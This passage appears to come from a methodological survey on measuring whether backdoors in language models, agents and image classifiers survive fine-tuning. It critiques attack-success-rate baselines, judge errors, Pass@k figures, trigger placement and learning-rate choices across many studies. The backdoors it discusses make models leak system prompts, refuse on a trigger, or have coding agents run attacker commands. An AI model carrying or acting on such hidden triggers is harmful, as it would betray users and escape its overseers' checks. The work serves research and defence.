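$$\max_c s_c \geq \frac{1}{K}$$

The most common predicted class must contain at least 10% of the inputs in a ten-class task and at least 50% in a two-class task, even if the backdoor no longer works. The share is usually higher when the classes are unequal. If 70% of the test emails are legitimate, an accurate spam filter with no working backdoor will label about 70% of them legitimate, whether or not they contain the trigger.

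Sha and colleagues planted backdoors in a 100-class image classifier and fine-tuned it for a ten-class task. They expected triggered images to end up in "the same (but random) class" and tested for "a certain class", but do not say how they chose it. For the simplest attack, they report that the attack success rate fell from 94.5% to 22.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 9.6% after their own method, which varies the learning rate. These results are hard to interpret because the 94.5% presumably refers to the original target class, which the fine-tuned model no longer has.

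The 9.6% can't be the share of images classified into the most common of the ten classes, since that would be at least 10%. It could be the share classified into some fixed class, including that class's own images. In that case, a backdoor that no longer worked would score about 10%, and the 22.1% left by ordinary fine-tuning would be about 13% after correcting for that baseline. If Sha and colleagues excluded the class's own images, all of the 22.1% would be errors, and finding how many the backdoor caused would require a clean control.

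Choosing the target label and computing the ASR on the same inputs adds a further error, because the choice favours whichever class is ahead by chance. If a trigger makes a ten-class model answer at random, the most common predicted class among 100 triggered images will typically account for about 15 of them, but the same class will account for about 10 of 100 new images. The researcher can avoid this error by splitting the triggered test inputs into two parts, choosing the label on one and computing the ASR on the other. The class that gains the most predictions when the trigger is added is a better choice of label than the most common class, which may simply be the largest. Splitting the data does not remove the $1/K$ floor. To remove that, the researcher also has to exclude inputs that already belong to the chosen class and measure the clean control on the same class.

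Selection across seeds can have a much larger effect. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a backdoored sentiment classifier with five seeds and identifies the label of one trigger each time:

| Seed | Label that the trigger produces | ASR for that label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 98% |
| 2 | Negative | 60% |
| 3 | Positive | 35% |
| 4 | Negative | 20% |
| 5 | Positive | 12% |

The mean over the five seeds is 45%. For an attacker who needs "positive", the mean is 29%, because the trigger pushes reviews toward "negative" with seeds 2 and 4, and those count as zero. The means estimate the attacker's prospects because the victim fine-tunes once, with a seed that the attacker can't choose. Taking the best result for each label, 98% for "positive" and 60% for "negative", overstates how well the backdoor survives because it assumes a lucky seed.

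Zhang and colleagues write that they "take the best ASR on each label in different seeds". Read literally, this is the selection in the example. But their tables give means and standard deviations over five seeds, so they may have taken the best of the six triggers for each label within each seed and then averaged. That would be easier to defend, because an attacker who can query the victim's model can try all six triggers and keep the best one. A fair test would still choose the trigger on one set of inputs and score it on another.

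Reporting the best of several models is legitimate only if the attacker could make the same selection. In one experiment, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 models for each attack and reported the one with the highest accuracy ratio among those that were at least 75% accurate on clean images. An attacker could do the same before publishing a model. Reporting the best of 50 fine-tuning runs would not be legitimate, because the victim does the fine-tuning.

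### Target behaviours that survive a change of task

A language model that answers in text doesn't need a new output layer for each task. It can learn to write "sports" or "business" and still be able to write anything else, so a target behaviour can remain well defined when the task changes completely. For example, *MetaBackdoor* used a dataset of programming tasks to plant a prompt-leaking backdoor, and could still measure its ASR, about 40%, after fine-tuning on the unrelated task of news classification.

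The score is also easier to interpret than one based on a label. In its tests before fine-tuning, *MetaBackdoor* counted a leak as accurate only if the response contained the exact system prompt. The prompts were ones the model had not seen in training, including strings of random characters, so a clean model would almost never reproduce one by accident. When the paper used a news category as the target instead, a clean model already scored 25%, as expected with four categories. An ASR of 40% for a category would fall to 20% after correcting for that baseline, while 40% for leaking the prompt needs almost no correction.

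Accuracy on triggered inputs would be a poor substitute here. It would fall by the same amount whether the model answered a news story with its system prompt or with nonsense, since neither answer classifies the story.

The 40% figure doesn't show how fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. The trigger is an input of at least 64 tokens, but the boundary was blurred even before fine-tuning. The model leaked its prompt on 15% of 60-token inputs and 100% of 67-token inputs. After fine-tuning, the backdoor could have become less reliable at every length, or it could have required longer inputs. Measuring the rate separately at each length would distinguish these. If the boundary had moved, an attacker could restore a high success rate by using longer inputs.

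## Scoring backdoors in models that generate text or act as agents

A chat model can express the same target behaviour in many wordings, and an agent can carry it out with many different commands. The measured attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the rule for deciding which outputs count as successes. It also depends on the number of outputs sampled per prompt, the position of the trigger and the format of the prompt. Changing any of these can change the measured ASR severalfold, even when the model stays the same.

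Different target behaviours need different scoring rules. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested four behaviours: denial of service, manipulated beliefs, compliance with harmful requests and prompt theft. Three of the four measurably persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A program can detect prompt theft by comparing text, but deciding whether an answer promotes a false belief takes judgement, so the same ASR means different things for the two behaviours.

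### Exact wording or restored behaviour

The strictest rule counts an attack as successful only if the model outputs one exact string. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024". They then tried two ways of switching the backdoor off inside the model. Ablation disables the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in the backdoor. Steering subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the model's internal activations at one layer. They reported that steering could bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero.

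In 2026 a researcher repeated both experiments and got broadly similar results when counting only the planted sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." But many of the answers that no longer matched were still refusals. For example, after steering at layer 20 of Llama-2, 69.5% of answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

The researcher then used another language model to sort every answer as good, strange, wrong or refused, and defined a behavioural ASR:

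$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of triggered prompts that get a good answer after the attempted removal, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share that would get one if the trigger had no effect. Steering looked much less successful by this measure:

| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent reduction, counting the exact sentence | 95% | 75% |
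| Good answers after steering | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Good answers expected | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Behavioural ASR before steering | 100% | 99.5% |
| Behavioural ASR after steering | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in behavioural ASR | 46% | 28% |

Even these figures are for the layer that gave the most good answers, which for Llama-2 was layer 11. Layer 20 scored best under the exact-sentence rule, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. This implies that only about 3% of answers at layer 20 were good and that the behavioural ASR there was still about 95%. Anyone who chose the layer by the exact-sentence rule would have reported removing 95% of the backdoor when only about 5% of the lost behaviour had been restored.

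Ablation was less effective on Llama-2. Disabling 32 attention heads lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 65% when only the exact refusal sentence counted, but the ASR was still about 99% when refusals in other words also counted.

These experiments tested ablation and steering, not fine-tuning, so they don't show how much exact matching overstates backdoor removal by fine-tuning. The same mistake could easily happen with fine-tuning. If the victim's training data contain refusals in a different style, the model may learn to refuse triggered requests in that style, and the exact-sentence ASR will fall to zero even though the model still refuses.

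Behavioural ASR can overstate how well a backdoor survives, because it counts every bad answer as a success for the attacker, even when the cause is damage from fine-tuning. Suppose a model gives good answers to 66% of ordinary prompts, and fine-tuning on a narrow task cuts this to 40%, with or without the trigger. If 66% is used as the expected share of good answers, the behavioural ASR is 39%, although the trigger no longer has any effect. The expected share should therefore be measured on the fine-tuned model, using the same prompts without the trigger. It also helps to report refusals separately from wrong answers, as the researcher did.

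Exact rules are easier to defend when the target is an action, since a command with the wrong address does nothing for the attacker. Zhan and colleagues count a success only if the coding agent issues a tool call with the specified upload command, file and destination, so describing the command in prose doesn't count. Hu and colleagues search the output for the command that downloads and runs the attacker's script, allowing any option flags. They also had a language model check whether a sample of the matching commands would work as written. The model judged that 98.5% would work for one type of trigger and 93.7% for another.

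That check can catch commands that the rule wrongly counts as attacks, but not attacks that the rule misses, such as a download through a different program. Reading a sample of the triggered outputs that the rule didn't count would show how common missed attacks are. This matters more after fine-tuning, which may change how the agent writes its commands.

### Errors made by a model judge

The judge in the replication was Gemini 3 Flash. To check it, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 91.4% of them. After reviewing the 24 disagreements, the researcher attributed 13 to the judge and 11 to human error, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for the human. Both figures may be a little high, because they count every answer the two agreed on as correct, and because the researcher read the judge's reasoning before settling the disagreements.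 But errors of this size can't explain the gap between 95% and 46%.

A judge with good overall accuracy can still distort a comparison between two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. (A TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 produce the first figure, and 0.76 and 0.16 the second.)

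A persistence study compares the same model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shortens the model's answers or changes their style, the judge's error rates may change, and the measured ASR will then change even if the backdoor hasn't. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook one model's distinctive way of declining for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. They cite another in which a judge counted outputs containing only an end-of-text marker as successful attacks. Such outputs are a particular risk when fine-tuning has damaged the model.

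Solving the equation for $\alpha$ gives a correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This has the same form as the correction for a clean control, which is the special case where the TPR is 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates by comparing the judge's labels with human ones. One judge in its simulations correctly labels 90% of true positives and 70% of true negatives. With that judge, a model whose backdoor was completely gone would have a measured ASR of 30%.

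The human labels should cover outputs from both before and after fine-tuning. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges validated on one model's outputs perform worse on other models' outputs, and many come close to random guessing. Those judges were deciding whether responses to adversarial prompts were harmful, which is harder than recognising a refusal, so the result is a reason to check a judge but doesn't show that all judges fail.

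### One sample or many

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same triggered prompt can set off the backdoor on one attempt and not on the next. Researchers can report Pass@1, the average success rate of a single sample, or Pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of $k$ samples succeeds.

Hu and colleagues mainly report Pass@32. They pretrained models of three sizes from scratch on text containing a small share of poisoned documents. They then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. One of their triggers, a file path containing a certain company's name, can appear in a user's own request. After all the clean training, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, had a Pass@32 of 92.7% for this trigger.

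By itself, that figure says little about how often a single attempt succeeds. Let $p_i$ be the probability that one sample for prompt $i$ contains the attacker's command. If the samples are independent, the expected Pass@32 is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^{32}$ over the prompts. The average of $p_i$ is highest if the command appears every time on 92.7% of prompts and never on the rest, which makes it 92.7%. It is lowest if every prompt has the same probability $p$. In that case

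$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927, \qquad p = 1 - 0.073^{1/32} \approx 0.079$$

For a given Pass@32, the average single-sample success rate is lowest when every prompt has the same rate. This is because raising a prompt's rate from 0% to 5% adds much more to its chance of at least one success in 32 samples than raising it from 50% to 55%. A Pass@32 of 92.7% is therefore compatible with an average single-sample rate anywhere from about 8% to 93%.

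The actual rate, in the paper's appendix, is 50.9%, the average of three training runs that ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. The other agents also fall well inside the ranges that their Pass@32 allows:

| Agent and trigger, after all clean training | Pass@32 | Single-sample rates this allows | Reported Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, file path | 92.7% | 7.9% to 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 51.9% | 2.3% to 51.9% | 10.9% |
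| 0.6 billion, file path | 13.1% | 0.4% to 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 billion, rare characters | 10.5% | 0.3% to 10.5% | 1.8% |

The choice of measure affects comparisons as well as the reported success rates. For the file-path trigger, the largest agent's Pass@32 is about seven times the smallest agent's, but its Pass@1 is about 70 times as high. Pass@32 can also hide a backdoor's decline. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the middle agent's Pass@32 fell from 55.9% to 51.9%, a relative drop of 7%, while its Pass@1 fell from 14.1% to 10.9%, a relative drop of 23%. If a strong backdoor has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every prompt, and fine-tuning halves that chance, Pass@32 stays above 99.9%.

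Sampling settings affect the two measures differently. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and took 49 samples per request under each of 49 settings. The single-sample success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), while the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature throughout. Higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Over 49 samples, even a small chance per sample gives a larger chance of at least one success.

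The control therefore needs the same number of samples and the same settings as the test it is compared with. In a separate test at high temperature, Chouldechova and colleagues got at least one success in 50 samples for 83% of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Success rates in backdoor controls also rise with more samples, though much less. In the agents of Hu and colleagues, the false trigger rate of at most 0.06% per sample corresponds to a Pass@32 of up to 1.0%.

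Pass@1 is the probability that the backdoor works on one occasion, for example when one user asks an agent to open one poisoned file. It is also the better measure of how much a backdoor has weakened. Pass@k is suitable when an attacker can retry the same prompt $k$ times, or when a victim wants to know whether the behaviour is still possible at all.

Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. But many users send different prompts, and Pass@32 repeats the same one. The aggregate risk defined by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is closer to that situation. It is the probability of at least one success when a model answers each of $n$ queries once:

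$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Retrying one prompt can help an attacker much less than reaching many different ones. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs with the rare-character trigger, Pass@32 was 20.0% and Pass@1 was 3.96%. For 32 prompts drawn at random and answered once each, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-0.0396)^{32}$, or about 73%. The gap arises because the backdoor worked often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. The paper's headline measure therefore understates the risk in the scenario it describes.

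Zhan and colleagues instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and score one output per prompt. This makes the test repeatable, but it doesn't measure how often a single random sample would trigger the backdoor. Suppose that on every prompt, one token decides whether an agent issues an ordinary command or the attacker's, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The greedy ASR is 0%, Pass@1 is 40% and Pass@32 is nearly 100%. A greedy ASR of zero after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone if the deployed agent will use random sampling.

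### Where the trigger sits

An agent may encounter a trigger in its first instructions or in a file it opens an hour later. To test this, Zhan and colleagues took recorded sessions from 100 software tasks, inserted the trigger comment and had the model write the next step. In their main setting, the comment goes on a random line of code in a randomly chosen message, either the task description or the output of a tool. In a second setting, it goes in the first eligible place, so little of the session comes before it.

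The victim in these experiments trains the model on successful sessions for 3,000 updates and then applies 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The ASR at random positions, which fell from 100% as described earlier, differed greatly from the ASR at the first position for one of the three model sizes:

| Model | Random position: after supervised fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning | First position: after supervised fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning |
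|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8%, 7% | 0%, 0% |
| 7 billion | 20%, 20% | 2%, 2% |
| 30 billion | 7%, 8% | 6%, 12% |
| 7 billion, earlier division of the data | 40%, 44% | 51%, 70% |

The same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% in one setting and 2% in the other. Someone who tested only the setting with the 2% rate could reasonably have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. During reinforcement learning, the model's success rate on ordinary benchmark tasks rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, while the backdoor stayed as it was.

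Triggers near the start are not always weaker. In the last row of the table, which comes from an earlier version of the experiment that divided the data differently, the first position gave the higher ASR. Some sessions in that version appeared in more than one training set, but the test set shared only one session with the data used to plant the backdoor and none with the victim's data, so leakage into the test set is an unlikely explanation. The reversal is also much larger than the one-point differences that 100 test cases can't resolve.

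The trigger's position can affect the ASR even before a victim trains the model. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024), a small language model learned a backdoor from film reviews that ended with the phrase "tell me seriously". The ASR was 99% with the phrase at the end of test reviews, 68% at the start and 35% at a random place. On longer reviews from another dataset, it was 73% with the phrase at the end and 14% at a random place. The latter is not far above the 7% measured on a clean control model with the phrase at the end.

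Testing at the position used in training doesn't guarantee the highest score either. When Raghuram and colleagues planted the backdoor with the phrase after the tenth word, the ASR was 85% with the phrase there but 97% with it at the end. Position made little difference for Hu and colleagues' largest agent, whose Pass@32 was 10.5% when the rare characters were placed in a block of text after the task and 12.5% when they were placed at a random point within the task.

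The trigger positions have to be the same before and after fine-tuning, or a change of position will look like an effect of training. Averaging over random positions can also hide differences between them. An ASR of 20% could mean that the trigger works one time in five everywhere, or that it works 40% of the time late in a session and never early on. Reporting the ASR separately for early and late positions would distinguish these cases. The difference matters because an attacker who can choose where to put the trigger will use the position that works better.

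The ASR can also depend on how many steps are scored. Zhan and colleagues score only the agent's next step, but in a real session the trigger may stay visible to the agent for many more. If each later step can also activate the backdoor, the ASR for a whole session will be higher than the one they report.

### The format of the prompt

Chat models and agents receive their input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where each turn begins. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned the template its developer will later use. If researchers test the backdoor in that template before fine-tuning, a low ASR may only mean that the model can't make sense of the prompt.

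Hu and colleagues give this explanation for an unusual pattern in their results, in which supervised fine-tuning on clean data raised the ASR. For the largest agent, both measures rose sharply at that stage and then stayed nearly level:

| File-path trigger, 4 billion parameters | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% |
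| After preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The backdoor was probably already there before clean fine-tuning, and the first test failed to trigger it. The pretrained models also scored about zero on ordinary command-line tasks in this format, which supports this explanation. Dividing the second Pass@32 by the first would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor three times as strong. Researchers can use the same check elsewhere, since a model's ASR in a given format is weak evidence about the backdoor if the model can't do its normal task in that format.

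But the format probably isn't the whole explanation. Pass@32 after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs, so one model produced the attacker's command for most prompts even in a template it had never learned. Testing the pretrained models in a format they could already follow, such as plain text with a few worked examples, would give a fairer baseline. Without that baseline, the results show that the backdoor survived preference training and reinforcement learning almost intact, but they don't show whether supervised fine-tuning weakened it.

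The score after fine-tuning could also fall if the victim uses a different template and the planted behaviour doesn't carry over to it. Hu and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the attacker doesn't know the victim's template. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which agent software the victim will use, so their figures don't show how well the backdoor would work with different software.

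## Choosing fine-tuning settings a real user would choose

Small changes to the fine-tuning settings can move the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to nearly zero. To find out what happens to real users, a researcher has to choose settings those users would choose, and choose them without looking at the ASR.

Besides the learning rate and batch size, users choose a schedule, which may raise or lower the learning rate during training, and an optimiser, the rule that turns errors on the training examples into changes to the weights. The number of steps follows from the batch size, the amount of data and the number of passes through it, which are called epochs:

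$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

The same number of epochs can mean very different amounts of training. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, with a batch size of 32, on several tasks. Their film-review dataset has 67,349 training sentences, which gives about 6,300 steps. Their toxicity dataset has less than a fifth as many examples, so the same settings give fewer than 1,300 steps.

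### Learning rate and batch size in text models

Kurita and colleagues took their main settings from the recipe published with BERT: a learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002), a batch size of 32 and three epochs. They added a schedule that lowers the learning rate steadily during training, and did no further tuning for each dataset. They then changed the settings for their strongest attack on the film-review task:

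| Change to the recipe | ASR | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.3% |
| Learning rate of 5e-5 | 65.0% | 90.1% |
| Batch size of 8 | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| SGD optimiser in place of Adam | 100% | 91.4% |
| Weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each step) | 100% | 91.3% |
| Learning rate of 5e-5 and batch size of 8 | 63.1% | 90.7% |

Of the settings changed one at a time, only the learning rate had much effect on the backdoor. With a batch size of 8, the model takes four times as many steps, so the weights could move up to four times as far in total. Raising the learning rate to 5e-5 allows only 2.5 times the distance, yet it weakened the backdoor far more. The size of each step seems to matter more than the total distance, at least for this attack and dataset.

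The SGD (stochastic gradient descent) result is harder to interpret. Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT, rescales its steps to move each weight by roughly the learning rate. SGD moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, which is often a much smaller step. If the learning rate stayed at 2e-5, SGD may hardly have moved the weights. The good accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the attacker had already trained the model on the same dataset. A fair comparison of optimisers needs a suitable learning rate for each.

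The higher learning rate and smaller batch size had less effect on the toxicity task. The strongest attack kept an ASR of 100%, and a simple backdoor kept 56.7%, compared with 39.5% on film reviews. The smaller number of steps may partly explain this. On spam, training failed at any learning rate above 2e-5, so Kurita and colleagues reported no result for the higher rate.

They also considered whether the backdoor had faded only because the victim's learning rate differed from the attacker's. When they planted the backdoor with the higher learning rate and smaller batch size, it survived no better, so the mismatch probably wasn't the cause.

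Li and colleagues measured the ASR across a range of learning rates. They describe 2e-5 to 5e-5 as the normal range for BERT. At 2e-5, every attack they tested worked on film reviews. The two older attacks began to weaken at 5e-5, and their ASR fell below 50% at 7e-5. At 1e-4, very little of the simple backdoor was left. A fivefold increase in learning rate was therefore enough to remove almost all of a working backdoor, and the decline began within the range ordinary users choose from.

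The main film-review results in that paper use a learning rate of 1e-4, which is twice the top of the normal range and is where the attacks differ most. The paper's own attack kept an ASR of 56.5% at 1e-4, but at 2e-5 there was little difference between it and the older attacks. The choice of 1e-4 isn't absurd, since the clean control still reached 92.5% accuracy, but the results apply to a user who trains more aggressively than most.

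The outcome can depend on the data, even within one paper and at one learning rate. Li and colleagues used 5e-5 for two spam datasets, and planted the simple backdoor with the victim's own dataset each time. The ASR was 82.1% on Lingspam and 33.6% on Enron. Lingspam is much smaller, so three epochs involve fewer steps, but the emails also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues could train on Enron at 5e-5 while Kurita and colleagues could not, so a learning rate that works in one laboratory's code may fail in another's.

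Zhang and colleagues found the same trend with NeuBA, the attack that ties triggers to fixed vectors inside the model. On all three of their text tasks, a higher learning rate lowered the ASR in BERT. It had less effect in VGGNet, an image classifier. For one traffic-sign task, they report an ASR of zero at high learning rates but explain that the model had failed to learn the task. We therefore can't use that result to judge whether the backdoor survived, and no user would deploy the model.

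### A watermark that did not fade

One study appears to contradict this pattern. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, planted backdoors for a benign purpose. The owner of a model adds a secret trigger so that they can later prove that someone else's fine-tuned model came from theirs. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews at five learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-3 and with five batch sizes from 8 to 128, and they report that the watermark was insensitive to both. (At 1e-3, the model failed to train.)

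Their backdoor differed from the earlier ones in at least two ways. Its trigger was a string of five common words rather than a single rare one. It also changed only the embeddings of those words, whereas Li and colleagues trained the whole model to insert their simple backdoor. Either difference could explain the result, and separating their effects would require changing one at a time.

Gu, Huang and colleagues also tested no learning rates between 2e-5 and 1e-4, the range where the older backdoors faded, so the study has no measurement at 5e-5, a common choice for BERT. This gap can't be the whole explanation, because at 1e-4 those backdoors were nearly gone and the watermark was not.

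The watermark was also less robust than this result suggests. In another experiment, Gu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a learning rate of 2e-5 and three epochs. The watermark's owner knew in advance which dataset the victim would use. The watermark worked on 99.92% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset, but on only 6.95% after fine-tuning on MNLI. The researchers suggest that MNLI's wider range of genres may be responsible. A sweep of learning rates on film reviews would not have revealed this failure.

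### Learning rates for LoRA

A suitable learning rate also depends on which weights the user trains. LoRA users usually choose a higher rate than they would for full fine-tuning. For example, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a standard LoRA recipe with a learning rate of 2e-4, one epoch and a batch size of 2. For some experiments on removing backdoors, it lowers the rate to 2e-5 because training was more stable at that rate.

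*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a default learning rate of 3e-5 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with two epochs of training to remove the backdoor. That rate may make LoRA training unusually gentle. If a backdoor survived LoRA but not full fine-tuning at 3e-5, the cause could be LoRA itself or a learning rate that few LoRA users would choose. Tuning the rate separately for each method would make the comparison fairer.

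Luong and Chen, who found that a backdoor could survive LoRA much better than full fine-tuning, chose learning rates from 2e-5, 2e-4 and 2e-3 to make sure training converged. This is a sensible criterion because it doesn't involve the backdoor. But the rates are ten times apart, and Li and colleagues found large differences within a factor of five. Luong and Chen also trained BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs, far longer than the three in the published BERT recipe.

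### Image models and the case for fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues make the strongest case that fine-tuning removes backdoors from image classifiers. Their evidence covers three kinds of user, and the role of the learning rate differs among them.

The first user downloads an image encoder and builds a classifier on it. *BadEncoder* tested its attack for users who freeze the encoder and train only the classifier. Sha and colleagues trained both parts, using the same learning rate they had used to train the encoder. One epoch reduced the ASR to 12.7%, compared with 99.8% for a frozen encoder. They argue that removing the backdoor this way requires no extra work, because many users already train the whole model to get better accuracy.

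A real user might fine-tune the encoder or freeze it. Someone with few images or little computing power may well freeze it, and the backdoor then works almost perfectly. A study that tests only one setting can report either complete survival or almost complete removal, depending on which it tests, so it needs to test both or justify leaving one out.

The second user fine-tunes a 100-class classifier for a ten-class task. As described earlier, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the reported ASR of the simplest attack from 94.5% to 22.1%, and part of that 22.1% may not come from the backdoor. The ASR had already fallen to 37.8% after one epoch and about 20% after 20. The last 80 epochs did not lower it further, so longer training at that learning rate was unlikely to help.

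Sha and colleagues then tried a schedule that repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. The high rates are meant to erase the backdoor and the low rates to restore accuracy. After ten epochs, the peak drops to 0.001. The ASR fell to 9.6% within three epochs, while the peak was still 0.1.

The third user already has a classifier for the right task and fine-tunes it on clean data only to remove a possible backdoor. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, an attack called Blended, whose trigger is a faint image laid over the whole picture, still had an ASR of 97.8%. The varying schedule lowered it to about 8%.

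In these results, ordinary fine-tuning left backdoors in place and the varying schedule removed them, but the ordinary settings may not have been good ones. When the second user's model contained a different backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.8% clean accuracy after 100 epochs, while the varying schedule reached 93.7%. A user who cared only about accuracy and tried several learning rates would probably have moved away from the ordinary setting, and might have removed the backdoor by accident.

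The ordinary learning rate is also in some doubt. Sha and colleagues say they fine-tuned at the original training rate, which they give as 0.001. But in their comparison of learning rates, they report that backdoors survive at the original rate and gradually fade when it rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, which implies an original rate of 0.0001. This tenfold difference matters because the learning rate had a large effect on whether backdoors survived. At 0.1, they disappeared within one epoch, though accuracy suffered.

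The amount of data can also change the result. With 20% of the clean training images, the varying schedule still reduced Blended's ASR to 4.4%, but with 10%, the ASR stayed at 95.4%. The model might need more varied images to forget the backdoor, or it might need more training steps. At a batch size of 256, an epoch has 20 steps on 5,000 images and 196 on the full 50,000, so if the number of epochs stayed the same, the model trained for about a tenth as many steps. Repeating the small dataset until the number of steps matched would separate the two explanations.

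Sha and colleagues made up for the missing data by raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3, while still using 10% of the images. On a 100-class dataset, the ASR of Blended fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. On the ten-class dataset, the change lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

### Ordinary users and defenders

An ordinary user doesn't suspect a backdoor and chooses settings for accuracy, cost and convenience, whereas a defender who suspects one trains to remove it. The defender may accept lower accuracy or an unusually high learning rate, and may have only a small set of clean examples from the model's original task.

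Researchers need typical settings to study whether a backdoor is likely to reach a finished product when ordinary users fine-tune the model. If they are studying whether a defender can remove the backdoor by fine-tuning without unacceptable drawbacks, they need to make a serious attempt to find settings that work. A defender might still succeed when the ASR is 100% under the published BERT recipe, and ordinary users might still be at risk even if a learning rate chosen to destroy backdoors reduces the ASR to zero.

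*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of a defender's settings. The defender has clean copies of 5% of the original training data, or 2,500 images for a standard ten-class dataset. The results show that the same settings can work well against one attack and barely affect another. Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 reduced the ASR of a backdoor triggered by a small white square from 95.03% to 1.48%, but reduced the ASR of the Blended attack only from 99.92% to 96.11%.

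Lin and colleagues also propose a stronger defence, which first sets the weights most associated with the backdoor to zero and then fine-tunes the model. They tested four learning rates for the fine-tuning stage:

| Learning rate | Average accuracy, eight attacks | Average ASR, eight attacks | Accuracy, Blended | ASR, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.83% | 15.37% | 92.88% | 29.33% |
| 0.001 | 92.50% | 7.12% | 92.85% | 15.19% |
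| 0.01 | 91.70% | 2.18% | 91.61% | 2.61% |
| 0.1 | 79.43% | 6.69% | 74.79% | 0.57% |

Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick 0.001. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.01, which lowers accuracy by less than a point and leaves far fewer successful attacks. The two kinds of user can therefore choose differently from the same results, though these figures describe the second stage of a defence and don't show what plain fine-tuning would achieve at each rate.

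Raising the learning rate further doesn't always help the defender. For an attack called Trojan, the attack success rate rose from 5.06% at a learning rate of 0.01 to 32.87% at 0.1, while accuracy fell to 73.83%. The false trigger rate would show how much of the increase came from damage to the model.

A real defender also couldn't choose a learning rate from this table, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. They could set a limit in advance, such as losing at most one point of accuracy, and use the highest learning rate that stays within it. Or they could plant backdoors of their own, find the settings that best remove them, and use those settings on the suspect model. A researcher who tries several rates and reports the one with the lowest ASR is using information that a defender wouldn't have.

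### A procedure for choosing settings

For ordinary users, the following procedure keeps the choice of settings separate from the result.

1. Start from a recipe that users of this model would find, such as the one in its model card (the documentation published with the weights) or in the paper that introduced it. Record the weights trained, learning rate, schedule, batch size, optimiser, epochs and number of examples, and work out the number of steps.
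2. Tune the settings on clean validation data only. Zhang and colleagues do a version of this when they keep the model that performs best on clean development data and only then report the ASR. If the labels of the official test set are secret, as they were for Li and colleagues, the validation data should come out of the training set so that the development set can serve as the test.
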